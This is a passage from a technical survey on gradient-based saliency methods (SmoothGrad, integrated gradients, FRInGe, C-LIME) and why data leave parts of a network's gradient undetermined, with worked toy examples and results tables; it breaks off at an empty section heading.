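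Suppose the bank records income and tax in thousands and rounds the tax to the nearest ten currency units, so a recorded tax can be wrong by up to 0.005. For an income of 50, all three scores lie within 0.005 of 5, although their gradients differ on whether tax counts for or against the applicant. More generally, if the data lie up to a distance s from the manifold and nobody would notice a difference of e between two models' outputs, the models' slopes normal to the manifold can differ by about e/s.

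Low-dimensional data also need not form a manifold. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives the example of three lines that meet at a point, like the letter Y. This shape is one-dimensional, but it is not a manifold because of the junction. At the junction, the data determine more of the gradient than the theorem suggests. If the Y lies in a plane, a differentiable function's values along two of the lines fix its slopes in two different directions, and therefore its whole gradient there. Everywhere else on the Y, the data leave the slope perpendicular to the line undetermined.

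Images of different classes may lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that they do. The proof changes little if the manifolds are some distance apart, because each patch can then intersect only one of them. In that case, d is the dimension of the manifold that contains the input. According to *MGPO* (2026), a single class typically has fewer dimensions than the full collection, so the ratio would be even smaller.

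For text, even the existence of a smooth surface is doubtful. Language models represent words and word fragments, called tokens, as vectors. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject a smooth, regular structure for these vectors. Either way, a vocabulary is a finite set of vectors, so no real text contains a token a tiny step away from an existing one. The model's outputs on real text therefore don't determine its slope in any direction with respect to a single token's vector.

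Even the tangent part is fixed only when two classifiers agree exactly on the whole manifold. Agreement on a finite test set or close agreement everywhere is not enough. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add a small, high-frequency sine wave, e sin(mx), to a model's loss. The loss changes by at most e, but each slope can change by up to m times e. With e = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while each slope can change by up to 10.

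### From possible functions to trained networks

The extension theorem covers all smooth functions and proves only that a suitable one exists, not that ordinary training would find it. A trained network could still have a tiny normal gradient, in which case the freedom in that gradient would do no harm. In the bank example, a fitting method that very slightly penalizes large weights would give weights close to (0.086, 0.034), which have no normal component.

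Bordt and colleagues measured the normal part of the gradient in trained networks. They used a generative model to produce digit images on a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional pixel space, so they knew the manifold exactly. In a network with ordinary training, the tangent part of the gradient was on average 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient. For a random vector the figure would be about √(10/1024), or 0.1, so training had aligned the gradient somewhat with the data. But the squared lengths of the tangent and normal parts add up to the squared length of the whole, so a gradient with a tangent share of 0.31 has a normal part 0.95 times as long as the whole.

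Enlarging the same images to 256 by 256 pixels kept the structure of the surface but added tens of thousands of normal directions. The gradient's tangent share fell, as the counting argument suggests. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it, raised the share on the original digits to 0.68, leaving the normal part only slightly longer than the tangent part. Srinivas and colleagues likewise find that robust training can shrink the normal part. The size of this free part therefore depends heavily on the training method.

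A classifier can be highly accurate even if its gradient has a large normal part. Bordt and colleagues built a classification problem and a classifier that makes no test errors on it. The classifier's gradient is entirely tangent for just under half of the inputs and entirely normal for just under half.

Results for two-layer ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, x), suggest that a large normal part can arise without any such construction. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that training on data in a flat subspace can leave the network with a large gradient at right angles to that subspace. In a similar setting, *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) shows that two networks with different random starting weights have nearly uncorrelated gradients. If that carries over to larger networks, two equally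 accurate models could give unrelated gradient maps for the same input.

### Adding one function to every logit

A classifier with several classes has another freedom, which does not depend on the data manifold. Srinivas and Fleuret add an arbitrary function g(x) to every logit. Writing f₁, f₂ and so on for the logits, the probability of class i becomes

e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = (e^g × e^fᵢ) / (e^g × Σⱼ e^fⱼ) = e^fᵢ / Σⱼ e^fⱼ

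Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves every probability unchanged for every possible input, because the factor e^g cancels in the softmax. But each logit's gradient changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and ∇g can point in any direction.

In the toy camera, adding 4x₃ to both logits raises day from 1.45 to 3.45 and night from 0.45 to 2.45, but the probability of day stays at 0.73. The day gradient changes from (2, 3, −1) to (2, 3, 3), so the third pixel now counts for day instead of against it. The tangent part also changes, from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 3, 3), so keeping only the tangent part does not help. Subtracting the day logit from both logits makes the day logit zero for every picture, which leaves its saliency map blank without changing the classifier's probabilities.

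Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19, an older image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They used Grad-CAM, which computes gradients with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. They added the same term to every logit, equal to ten times the total activity at the top-left position of that layer. The logit-based maps then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the target object was a football or a dog. Maps based on probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added term, because the training loss does not depend on it.

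The common part of the logits can also vary without any tampering. Each logit is the sum of two terms:

fᵢ = log pᵢ + log Σⱼ e^fⱼ

The second term is the same for every class. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret it as the model's implicit measure of how probable the input is. On that reading, a logit gradient reflects both what favors the class and what makes the picture look typical. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found that, in a robustly trained network, changing an image's brightness shifts the logits together, even though ordinary training doesn't reward a link between brightness and this shared shift.

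Some newer training methods restrict the shift. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes two that keep the logits of language models from growing too large. One, μ-centring, subtracts the average of the output layer's weight vectors from each of them, so the average logit is zero for every input and no common shift remains free. The other, z-loss, adds a penalty that grows as log Σⱼ e^fⱼ moves away from a set value. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that this penalty, unlike the usual cross-entropy loss, responds to a common shift. But z-loss acts only on training inputs, so it need not control the slope of the shift in directions normal to the data.

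Several gradients escape the problem because ∇g cancels out of them:

- the gradient of the difference between two logits, ∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ
- the gradient of a logit minus the average of all the logits
- the gradient of the log probability, ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, which is also the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed
- the gradient of the probability, which is pᵢ times the gradient of the log probability

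The last two always point the same way, so at any one input they produce the same map up to its overall scale. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas compared maps based on probabilities and log probabilities and rarely saw a noticeable difference. Both gradients have a practical weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the loss gradient is close to zero when the model is very confident, so small amounts of noise can dominate it. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the rival class. If the rival to day is night, the map explains why the model prefers day to night, not why it prefers day to other classes.

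In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026), Setpal and Liu found the same freedom in class activation maps, which score each region of an image for each class. In the version they study, the scores for a class add up to its logit, so adding the same arbitrary grid of numbers to every class's map leaves all the probabilities unchanged. When developers use the maps in training to penalise reliance on the background, the network could satisfy the penalty by changing all its maps in this way, without relying on the background any less. Setpal and Liu therefore use the difference between two classes' maps, or subtract the average map, as *DiffGradCAM* (2025) had done for Grad-CAM.

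Subtraction removes only what all the classes share. Adding a grid of numbers that sum to zero to one class's map would also leave every logit unchanged, but would still change the differences.

The same limit applies to gradients. The bank's loan classifier has a single score, so it has no second logit to shift, but the data still don't determine its gradient in the normal direction. In the toy camera, adding the earlier term 10(x₃ − x₂) to the day logit alone changes the gradient of day minus night by (0, −10, 10).

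| Gradient | Changes if one logit gains a term that is zero on all real data | Changes if every logit gains the same function |
|---|---|---|
| One logit | Yes | Yes |
| One logit, tangent part only | No | Yes |
| Log probability, or difference of two logits | Yes | No |
| Log probability, or difference of two logits, tangent part only | No | No |

### Predictions that are directions

A similar problem affects networks that predict a direction, such as where a person is looking. These networks output a vector z, and a fixed final step divides z by its length, so z and 2z represent the same direction. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, multiply z by a positive function c(x) that equals 1 at the input they are explaining. This leaves the predicted direction unchanged for every input, but if the explanation uses the gradient of a score s(z) computed from the raw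 output, that gradient changes there by (z · ∇s)∇c.

If z = (3, 4) and the score s is its first coordinate, then z · ∇s = 3, so the input gradient changes by 3∇c, where ∇c can be any vector. The change is zero for every c only if ∇s is perpendicular to z, which is true of any score computed from the normalised direction. Bin Zaqy and Bent identify the softmax shift as the same problem in classifiers, except that the common term is added rather than multiplied.

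Bin Zaqy and Bent tested how much the normalisation matters on artificial images in which one half determines the direction of z and the other half only its length. Separate branches of the network process the two halves, so the second half cannot affect the prediction. For directions in three dimensions, Grad-CAM applied to the raw outputs still put 72 percent of its total score on the second half. When they took the normalisation into account, the figure was at most 0.04 percent.

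Those figures come from 30 test images and a network designed to keep the halves separate. When a single network processed both halves, the choice between raw and normalised outputs made almost no difference to Grad-CAM. The freedom exists in both designs, but its effect depends on whether the network computes length and direction from separate features. Accounting for the normalisation still leaves the part of the gradient normal to the manifold undetermined, because a term that is zero on every real image can change the predicted direction off the manifold.

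## How fast gradients change, and what averaging them does

Real data determine the part of a gradient that is tangent to the data manifold, but even that part describes only how the output changes over an infinitely small step. In a deep network, the slope may be quite different a short distance away. The usual remedy is to average gradients over a wider region, but this brings in more of the unrealistic inputs that cause trouble for LIME.

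### Networks that are linear in pieces

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given network input. The network is linear across inputs that share the same on/off pattern, because every layer then only multiplies and adds. These inputs form a linear region, and the gradient is constant throughout it.

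At the border between two regions, some unit's sum passes through zero. The unit outputs nothing on one side and almost nothing just across the border, so the network's output does not jump. The gradient does, because the unit's full slope appears at once. Take a network that looks at a single pixel of brightness x:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x − 0.2) − 3 max(0, x − 0.5)

The slope is 0 below a brightness of 0.2, 2 between 0.2 and 0.5, and −1 above 0.5. At a brightness of 0.49, the output is 0.58 and the slope is 2. At 0.51, the output is 0.59 and the slope is −1. The gradient therefore shows brightness raising the output for one picture and lowering it for the other, even though the pictures and their outputs are nearly identical.

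Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues point out in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that the number of linear regions in a deep network can grow exponentially with depth, and the number of borders where the gradient jumps grows with it. For example, a layer of two units can compute the function T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two peaks, and adding a third copy produces four. Chaining ten copies produces a zigzag with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces, each with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024.

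### A zero slope and a steep ripple

A slope can miss a decisive feature entirely. Let the output be

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

which rises from 0 for a black pixel to 1 at half brightness and then stays at 1. For a pixel of brightness 0.8 the gradient is zero, yet turning the pixel black takes the output from 1 all the way to 0. Researchers call this saturation. It breaks a requirement that Sarpong and Commey list among the standard axioms for attributions: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

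The opposite error is a large slope with a negligible effect on the output. For example, the function f(x) = x plus 0.01 times the ten-layer zigzag never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope is always 11.24 or −9.24. A neighbouring pixel with a steady slope of 2 has about twice the effect over any change large enough to see, but the gradient map ranks it lower. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so the slope of f changes sign about four times between adjacent levels.

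The derivative at a point limits how much a function can change over a finite step only if there is a limit on how fast the derivative varies. If the slope changes by at most K per unit of distance, a linear estimate over a step of length h is wrong by at most Kh²/2. A ReLU network has no such K across the borders between its linear regions, because the slope jumps there.

### Shattered gradients

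Balduzzi and colleagues studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. Their simplest networks had one number as input, one as output, and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, all with random starting weights. They computed the output's slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope varied like a random walk. As the input increases, units switch on one at a time and each adds its own random weight to the slope, so neighbouring inputs have similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one grid point didn't help predict the slope at the next.

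They then proved that in a plain feedforward network, where each layer feeds only the next, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is 1/2^L after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten. The gradient is a sum over all routes through the network, and each route contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on. Since the weights are random, different routes are uncorrelated, so two gradients can correlate only through routes that are on for both inputs. The proof assumes that each input switches on half of the units in every layer and that a quarter are on for both. Half of the units that are on for one input are therefore also on for the other, so each layer halves the correlation.

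Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The skipped part is the same for both inputs, so each layer multiplies the correlation by 3/4 instead of 1/2. Most residual networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the input of each unit to a standard mean and spread. With skip connections and batch normalisation together, the correlation falls only as 1/(β√L), where β is a factor that shrinks what each layer adds. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 if β is 1 and 0.7 if β is 0.1. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

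These results hold for networks at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen with training. The theorem also does not specify how close two inputs must be to have similar gradients. Two inputs in the same linear region have identical gradients at any depth, but the assumption about half and quarter excludes such pairs. That assumption holds on average with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, units in deep plain networks tend to be always on or always off, which makes the network closer to linear.

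Some evidence suggests that the problem persists after training. Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a trained image classifier from 2014 without skip connections. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did. This test covered only one clip and one network. Studies of newer networks have measured related properties, such as how grainy a single map is or how well the maps of two networks agree, but not the correlation in the theorem.

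### Whether the grain is noise

On photographs, gradient maps typically look like scattered specks. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) collects three explanations that others had offered. The specks may mark pixels that do matter to the network. They may be meaningless local variation caused by jumps in the gradient. Or saturation may hide the features that matter, so the object doesn't stand out.

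Kim and colleagues tested the first explanation by replacing the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with random pixels, so that the corner carried no information about the class. A convolutional network trained on these images was about as accurate as before, but its gradient maps were still nonzero in the corner. From this they conclude that gradient maps can highlight irrelevant features, though they add that this may not account for all of the noise. But the corner was irrelevant only to the task. The nonzero gradients show that the network's output still responded to at least tiny changes in those pixels, and a faithful attribution should reveal that.

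Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the grain in gradient maps is real. They split each map into coarse and fine patterns, much as a sound can be split into low and high notes, and compute an average called the expected frequency, which is higher for grainier maps. For data such as images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, their theory links the fine grain of the map to sharp changes in the network's function, and so to the network's use of fine detail.

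To test the link, they replaced ReLU with softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), which rounds off ReLU's corner at zero. The corner sharpens as β grows, and the limit is ReLU. Sharper activations gave grainier maps on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. On Imagenette, the expected frequency, in their units, was 0.390 for a ReLU network and 0.202 for a softplus network trained with β = 0.9.

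Smoothing a map after training leaves the network's sharp changes in place. SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU network's value from 0.390 to 0.286. Mehrpanah and colleagues use this difference of 0.104 to estimate what they call the explanation gap, the distance between the real model's gradient and the smoother stand-in's. For the softplus network, the difference was only 0.005 because there was little left to smooth.

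The estimate is loose because two maps can have the same expected frequency but highlight opposite corners of the picture. Integrated gradients had a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although it measures something different from the plain gradient. A large gap is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but a small gap does not show that the explanation is faithful.

Training with smoother activations also lowers accuracy. For their main comparison, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once a network reached a fixed accuracy, 60 percent on Imagenette. When they let training continue, the smoother networks ended up less accurate than the sharper ones. A network trained this way is also a different model from the ReLU network, so its clean map cannot explain the ReLU network's decisions.

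They also measured larger networks pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet50, a residual network, had an expected frequency of 0.263, and the vision transformer ViT-B16 had 0.222. SmoothGrad changed these values by 0.017 and 0.001. The transformer's lower value seems to come from its architecture rather than from GELU, its smooth activation function. When they trained two such transformers from scratch on Imagenette, the one with GELU scored 0.248 and the one with ReLU scored 0.239, the reverse of what their theory predicts.

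In their smaller networks, depth made little difference and batch normalisation made maps much grainier. They note that this is hard to reconcile with the work of Balduzzi and colleagues. The conflict may arise partly because expected frequency measures how scores vary between the pixels of one map, while shattering is about how the gradient varies between inputs. A map can be smooth across the picture and still change completely when the picture changes slightly, so the transformer's low expected frequency doesn't prove that its gradients are stable.

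### SmoothGrad and the blurred model

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the simplest way of averaging, which is to take the mean of the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. This is often described as cleaning up the gradient of the model f. It is more exact to call it the gradient of another model,

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + ε)

where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Moving x moves all the noisy copies by the same amount, so the slope of the average equals the average of the slopes. With enough samples, SmoothGrad is therefore a perfectly accurate gradient map of a blurred version of the classifier.

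For a single ReLU, max(0, x), the averaged slope is the probability that x + ε is positive, so it rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a few multiples of σ instead of jumping. Averaging works very well on the ripple, where noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 brings the slope from 11.24 or −9.24 to almost exactly 1. It does little for saturation. For the pixel at brightness 0.8, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 reaches the sloping part below 0.5 only about 2 percent of the time, so the averaged slope is just 0.05 and the pixel still looks unimportant.

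*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range for an image. A black pixel, for example, ends up below black half of the time. The paper treats the probability of such values as noise inherent to the method and measures it at up to 12.6 percent.

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the standard deviation of the noise, σ, is normally 10 to 20 percent of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel value. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers. With σ = 0.15, a noisy copy shifts by about 0.15 along any one direction, but its Euclidean distance from the original is 0.15 × √150,528, or about 58. If photographs have at most 43 tangent directions, as Pope and colleagues estimated, less than 2 percent of that length lies along the manifold.

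σ also determines which features of the function the map can show. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) describe the gradient as a filter that amplifies rapid variation and the noise as one that removes it. For a wave sin(ωx), the averaged slope has an amplitude of ω e^(−σ²ω²/2), which is greatest at ω = 1/σ. A given σ therefore emphasises waves about 6σ long over longer and shorter ones. They warn that a user can adjust σ until the map looks as expected, and that a different σ may produce a map that contradicts it.

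### Stability and closeness to the original map

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) derive an upper limit on how much a smoothed map changes when one training example changes, and this limit falls as the noise level σ rises. They also prove that the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient is at most a constant times σ√m, where m is the number of input values. They call this distance a fidelity error, but it differs from fidelity in LIME, which compares a surrogate's outputs with a classifier's.

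The experiments compared the maps for the same test images from two ResNet50 networks, each trained on a separate set of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. They also compared ready-made networks of different designs, including Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images. The overlap is the number of pixels in the top 500 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 500 of at least one.

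| Networks compared | Similarity, plain | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different photographs | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

In the first row, two networks of the same design, trained for the same task, share roughly 57 of their 500 highest-scoring pixels. Smoothing with σ at 15 percent of the pixel range raises this to about 109, but almost four fifths of the top pixels still differ. The newer designs are no more consistent.

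Ye and Farnia report both the overlap between maps and the distance between them. Overlap is better evidence here, because averaging gradients that point in different directions shrinks the result, and two maps with small values are close together whatever they highlight. Measured by distance, blank maps would be perfectly stable. Stability is also useful only for some purposes. Ye and Farnia suggest that people who want to learn about the world from a model need maps that don't depend on chance effects of training, but that those effects are what someone needs to see when looking for the cause of one wrong prediction.

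### Where SmoothGrad and LIME meet

Averaging makes gradient saliency very similar to LIME. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs. It draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the input and fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs. Unlike LIME, it has no on-off features, proximity weights or penalty on large coefficients. They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same attribution if both use the same noise.

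With one feature, the argument takes three steps.

1. The slope of the best-fitting line through a cloud of points is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a, where a is the noisy input. C-LIME therefore converges to cov(a, f(a))/σ².
2. The normal density p around x has the derivative p′(a) = −(a − x)p(a)/σ².
3. Integration by parts then gives cov(a, f(a)) = σ² × (average of f′(a)), a result known as Stein's lemma. Dividing by σ² leaves the average slope, which is SmoothGrad.

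For the second pixel of the toy camera, which contributes 3x² to the day logit, both methods give 3 at half brightness. The average of the slope 6a is 6 × 0.5 = 3, and the covariance of a with 3a² is 3σ², which gives 3 when divided by the variance σ².

The integration by parts requires a continuous function. A decision tree's output is flat except for sudden steps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and SmoothGrad gives every feature a score of zero. C-LIME still fits a nonzero slope across a step.

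Agarwal and colleagues also show that, for both methods, the limit on how much an attribution can change between nearby inputs is proportional to the model's steepest gradient divided by σ. This limit does not depend on the number of features. However, the number of samples their guarantee requires grows slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME, and only with its logarithm for SmoothGrad. In experiments with small networks on three datasets with at most 15 features, about 100 samples were enough for the two methods to give similar attributions. The experiments did not include images, where the numbers of features and samples would be far larger.

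The theorem does not cover the released LIME software, but it shows that the choice of samples can matter more than the choice between fitting a surrogate and averaging gradients. Both methods give the same attribution when they use the same noise, and that attribution also reflects how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

### Integrated gradients

Noise around the input could not reach the sloping part of the saturated function. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages along a path that is certain to cross it. The path is the straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the input x. The score of feature i is

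IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The score is the change in the feature times its average slope along the line. For the saturated pixel, the slope is 2 until the brightness reaches 0.5 and 0 from there to 0.8. The average slope is 1.25, so the score is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the pixel's full effect. For the rippled pixel, the ups and downs cancel, and the score is within 0.01 of the pixel's brightness.

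For the toy camera's picture (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) and a black baseline, the scores are 1.2, 0.75 and −0.5. They add up to 1.45, the picture's day logit minus the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable model. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the path is the sum of each feature's slope times that feature's rate of change. Integrating this sum from the baseline to the picture gives the difference in output.

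Several proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms. According to Sarpong and Commey, each proof fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. The proofs support using a straight line if one has already decided to use a path from a baseline, but they do not show that the model behaves sensibly on the inputs along that line.

The inputs along the path from the baseline are often unlike real data. With a black baseline, the path is a photograph that gradually brightens, and its early images are much dimmer than those in the training data. With a random noise baseline, the midpoint is a photograph covered in static. In a table, the path from a typical record to an applicant's may include a record with a marital status halfway between married and unmarried. For text, the usual baseline is a vector of zeros, and the vectors along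 the path correspond to no word.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, argue that black and noise images are both outliers for most pretrained models, so explanations relative to them may have little meaning. They suspect that no baseline used for every input can stay close to the data. A black baseline also gives dark objects almost no score, because the factor xᵢ − bᵢ, the difference between each pixel and the baseline, is close to zero.

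Even when every input on the path is realistic, the data do not determine the scores of individual features. In the toy camera, every picture on the straight line from black to (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) has equal second and third pixels, as real pictures do. Adding the term 10(x₃ − x₂) still changes the scores to 1.2, −4.25 and 4.5, just as it changed LIME's coefficients. The data fix the total at 1.45, but how it is divided among the features depends on the normal part of the gradient.

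### Repairing the path

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the straight line, and *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) reviews and tests several of them. Guided integrated gradients changes features with small slopes first, to avoid stretches where the gradient is erratic. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Manifold integrated gradients uses a generative model to keep the path close to realistic images, so its explanations also depend on that model. Expected gradients keeps straight lines but averages over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data.

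FRInGe starts from the photograph and moves towards any image for which the classifier gives every class the same probability, which avoids having to choose a baseline image.

1. Take the square root of each class probability. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so they describe a point on a sphere.
2. Draw the shortest arc on the sphere from this point to the one for equal probabilities, and mark evenly spaced waypoints along it.
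3. Change the photograph in small steps so that the classifier's prediction follows the waypoints. Limits on each step keep both the prediction and the pixels from changing too much at once, and a penalty discourages speckled changes.
4. For each step, multiply every pixel's slope by that pixel's change, and add up the results.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The insertion score starts with a blurred photograph, restores the pixels with the highest scores first, and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence returns. The deletion score blurs the highest-scoring pixels first, so a lower deletion score is better. A third measure, magnitude-aligned insertion, also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in confidence. The table gives the results for two of the networks.

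| Method | Magnitude-aligned insertion: ResNet-18, Inception-v3 | Insertion: ResNet-18, Inception-v3 | Deletion: ResNet-18, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.443, 0.673 | 0.415, 0.647 | 0.178, 0.271 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.488, 0.660 | 0.477, 0.690 | 0.122, 0.206 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.577, 0.735 | 0.563, 0.758 | 0.096, 0.174 |
| FRInGe | 0.597, 0.761 | 0.492, 0.709 | 0.130, 0.240 |

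FRInGe beat plain integrated gradients on every measure in the table, and it had the best magnitude-aligned insertion score of the eleven methods on five of the six networks. But the blurred path did better on ordinary insertion and deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the blurred path may benefit because the test also uses blur. FRInGe may also have an advantage, since they tuned its settings for each network on a score that included insertion and deletion.

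The gains did not extend to stability. Under small disturbances to the input, FRInGe's maps typically changed less than those of integrated gradients on two networks and more on the other four. The method also doesn't check that the images on its path are realistic. They only have to produce the right predictions and be reasonably smooth, and the last one may not give every class equal probability. The scores then explain the difference between the photograph and the image the procedure reached. All six networks are older convolutional designs, so the benefit for transformers is unknown.

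### How large the neighbourhood should be

Every method in this section requires a choice of how far from the input to probe the model. Goh and colleagues describe the trade-off for SmoothTaylor, a relative of SmoothGrad that multiplies each noisy copy's gradient, feature by feature, by the copy's distance from the input. The copies must be close enough to the input for a linear approximation to be acceptable, but spread over enough linear regions for the shattered gradients to average out.

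Averaging over a very small neighbourhood gives an explanation that may change with the next video frame or random seed. A large neighbourhood gives a steadier explanation, but it describes the network's behaviour on inputs where training did little to constrain it. This trade-off is worse in high dimensions. To remove 99 percent of a ripple's slope, the noise needs a standard deviation of about half the ripple's wavelength. In an ImageNet photograph, that noise is added to each of 150,528 numbers, so the samples end up nearly 200 wavelengths from the original.

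The conflict between small and large neighbourhoods is mild or absent if the network is close to linear over the changes that interest the reader. One can test this by computing the map for several values of σ. Getting the same map at every scale would rule out the problems in this section, but the part of the gradient normal to the data could still be arbitrary.

The ripple may also be much finer than the noise already in the data. Sampling with a standard deviation of only 0.002, half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, was enough to blur the zigzag. Samples that close to a photograph are as realistic as the photograph for most purposes. Realism becomes a problem when a network's slope varies over the same distances as real images do, or over longer ones.

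Tables with a few weakly related columns are less of a problem, because randomly changing a record often produces another plausible record. This happened with the radius and texture of cell nuclei in Burger's test. There is also no conflict for an engineer worried about a dirty camera lens, because the engineer is asking about damaged images.

Averaging gradients over a wide region also does little harm if the network has off-manifold robustness. Ordinary training does not guarantee this robustness, but some kinds of training increase it.

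## How training choices shape the gradient

Real data do not determine the part of a gradient normal to the data manifold, so in a trained network that part comes from the starting weights and the training procedure. Weight decay, input noise and adversarial training can all shrink it. Training on masked inputs instead teaches the model what to output on the kind of altered input that LIME uses.

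### A linear model

Let a model's score be w · x, and train the weights w by gradient descent on the squared error. For a record x with target y, each step is

w ← w − η (w · x − y) x

where η is the learning rate. The change is always a multiple of x. If all the records lie in a flat subspace, every step lies in it too, so training never touches the part of w normal to the subspace. That part keeps its random starting value.

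Suppose the bank whose customers always pay 0.4 times their income in tax trains two such models to output 0.1 times income, each from a different random start.

| Starting weights on income and tax | After training | After 1,000 steps with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | (−0.059, 0.397) | (0.033, 0.168) |
| (0.2, −0.5) | (0.286, −0.466) | (0.160, −0.149) |

Without weight decay, the two models, which differ only in their random initialization, both fit every record perfectly, but tax counts for the applicant in one and against them in the other.

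Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, so every step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Fitting the data restores the tangent part but not the normal part, so after T steps (1 − ηλ)^T of the normal part remains. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, 37 percent remains after 1,000 steps, and the two models' weights on tax still have opposite signs. After 5,000 steps less than 1 percent remains, and both models have weights close to the shared tangent part, (0.086, 0.034). The table ignores the penalty's small effect on the tangent part.

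Random noise on the inputs has a similar effect. If each input number gets independent noise ε with standard deviation σ, then w · ε averages zero and has variance σ²|w|², so

average of (w · (x + ε) − y)² = (w · x − y)² + σ²|w|²

The second term penalizes the weights, like weight decay. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) give the approximate version for non-linear models in *Staying on the Manifold*. If the model already fits its training targets, small noise adds a penalty proportional to σ² times the squared length of the input gradient.

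They also show that noise restricted to tangent directions penalises only the tangent part of the gradient. To improve predictions, they recommend noise that follows the manifold, which beat ordinary noise on highly curved surfaces. For saliency maps, the advice is nearly the reverse, because only noise that leaves the manifold penalises the normal part of the gradient. By the same reasoning, training on cropped or brightened photographs should do little to control the normal part, since those are still realistic photographs.

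### Two-layer ReLU networks

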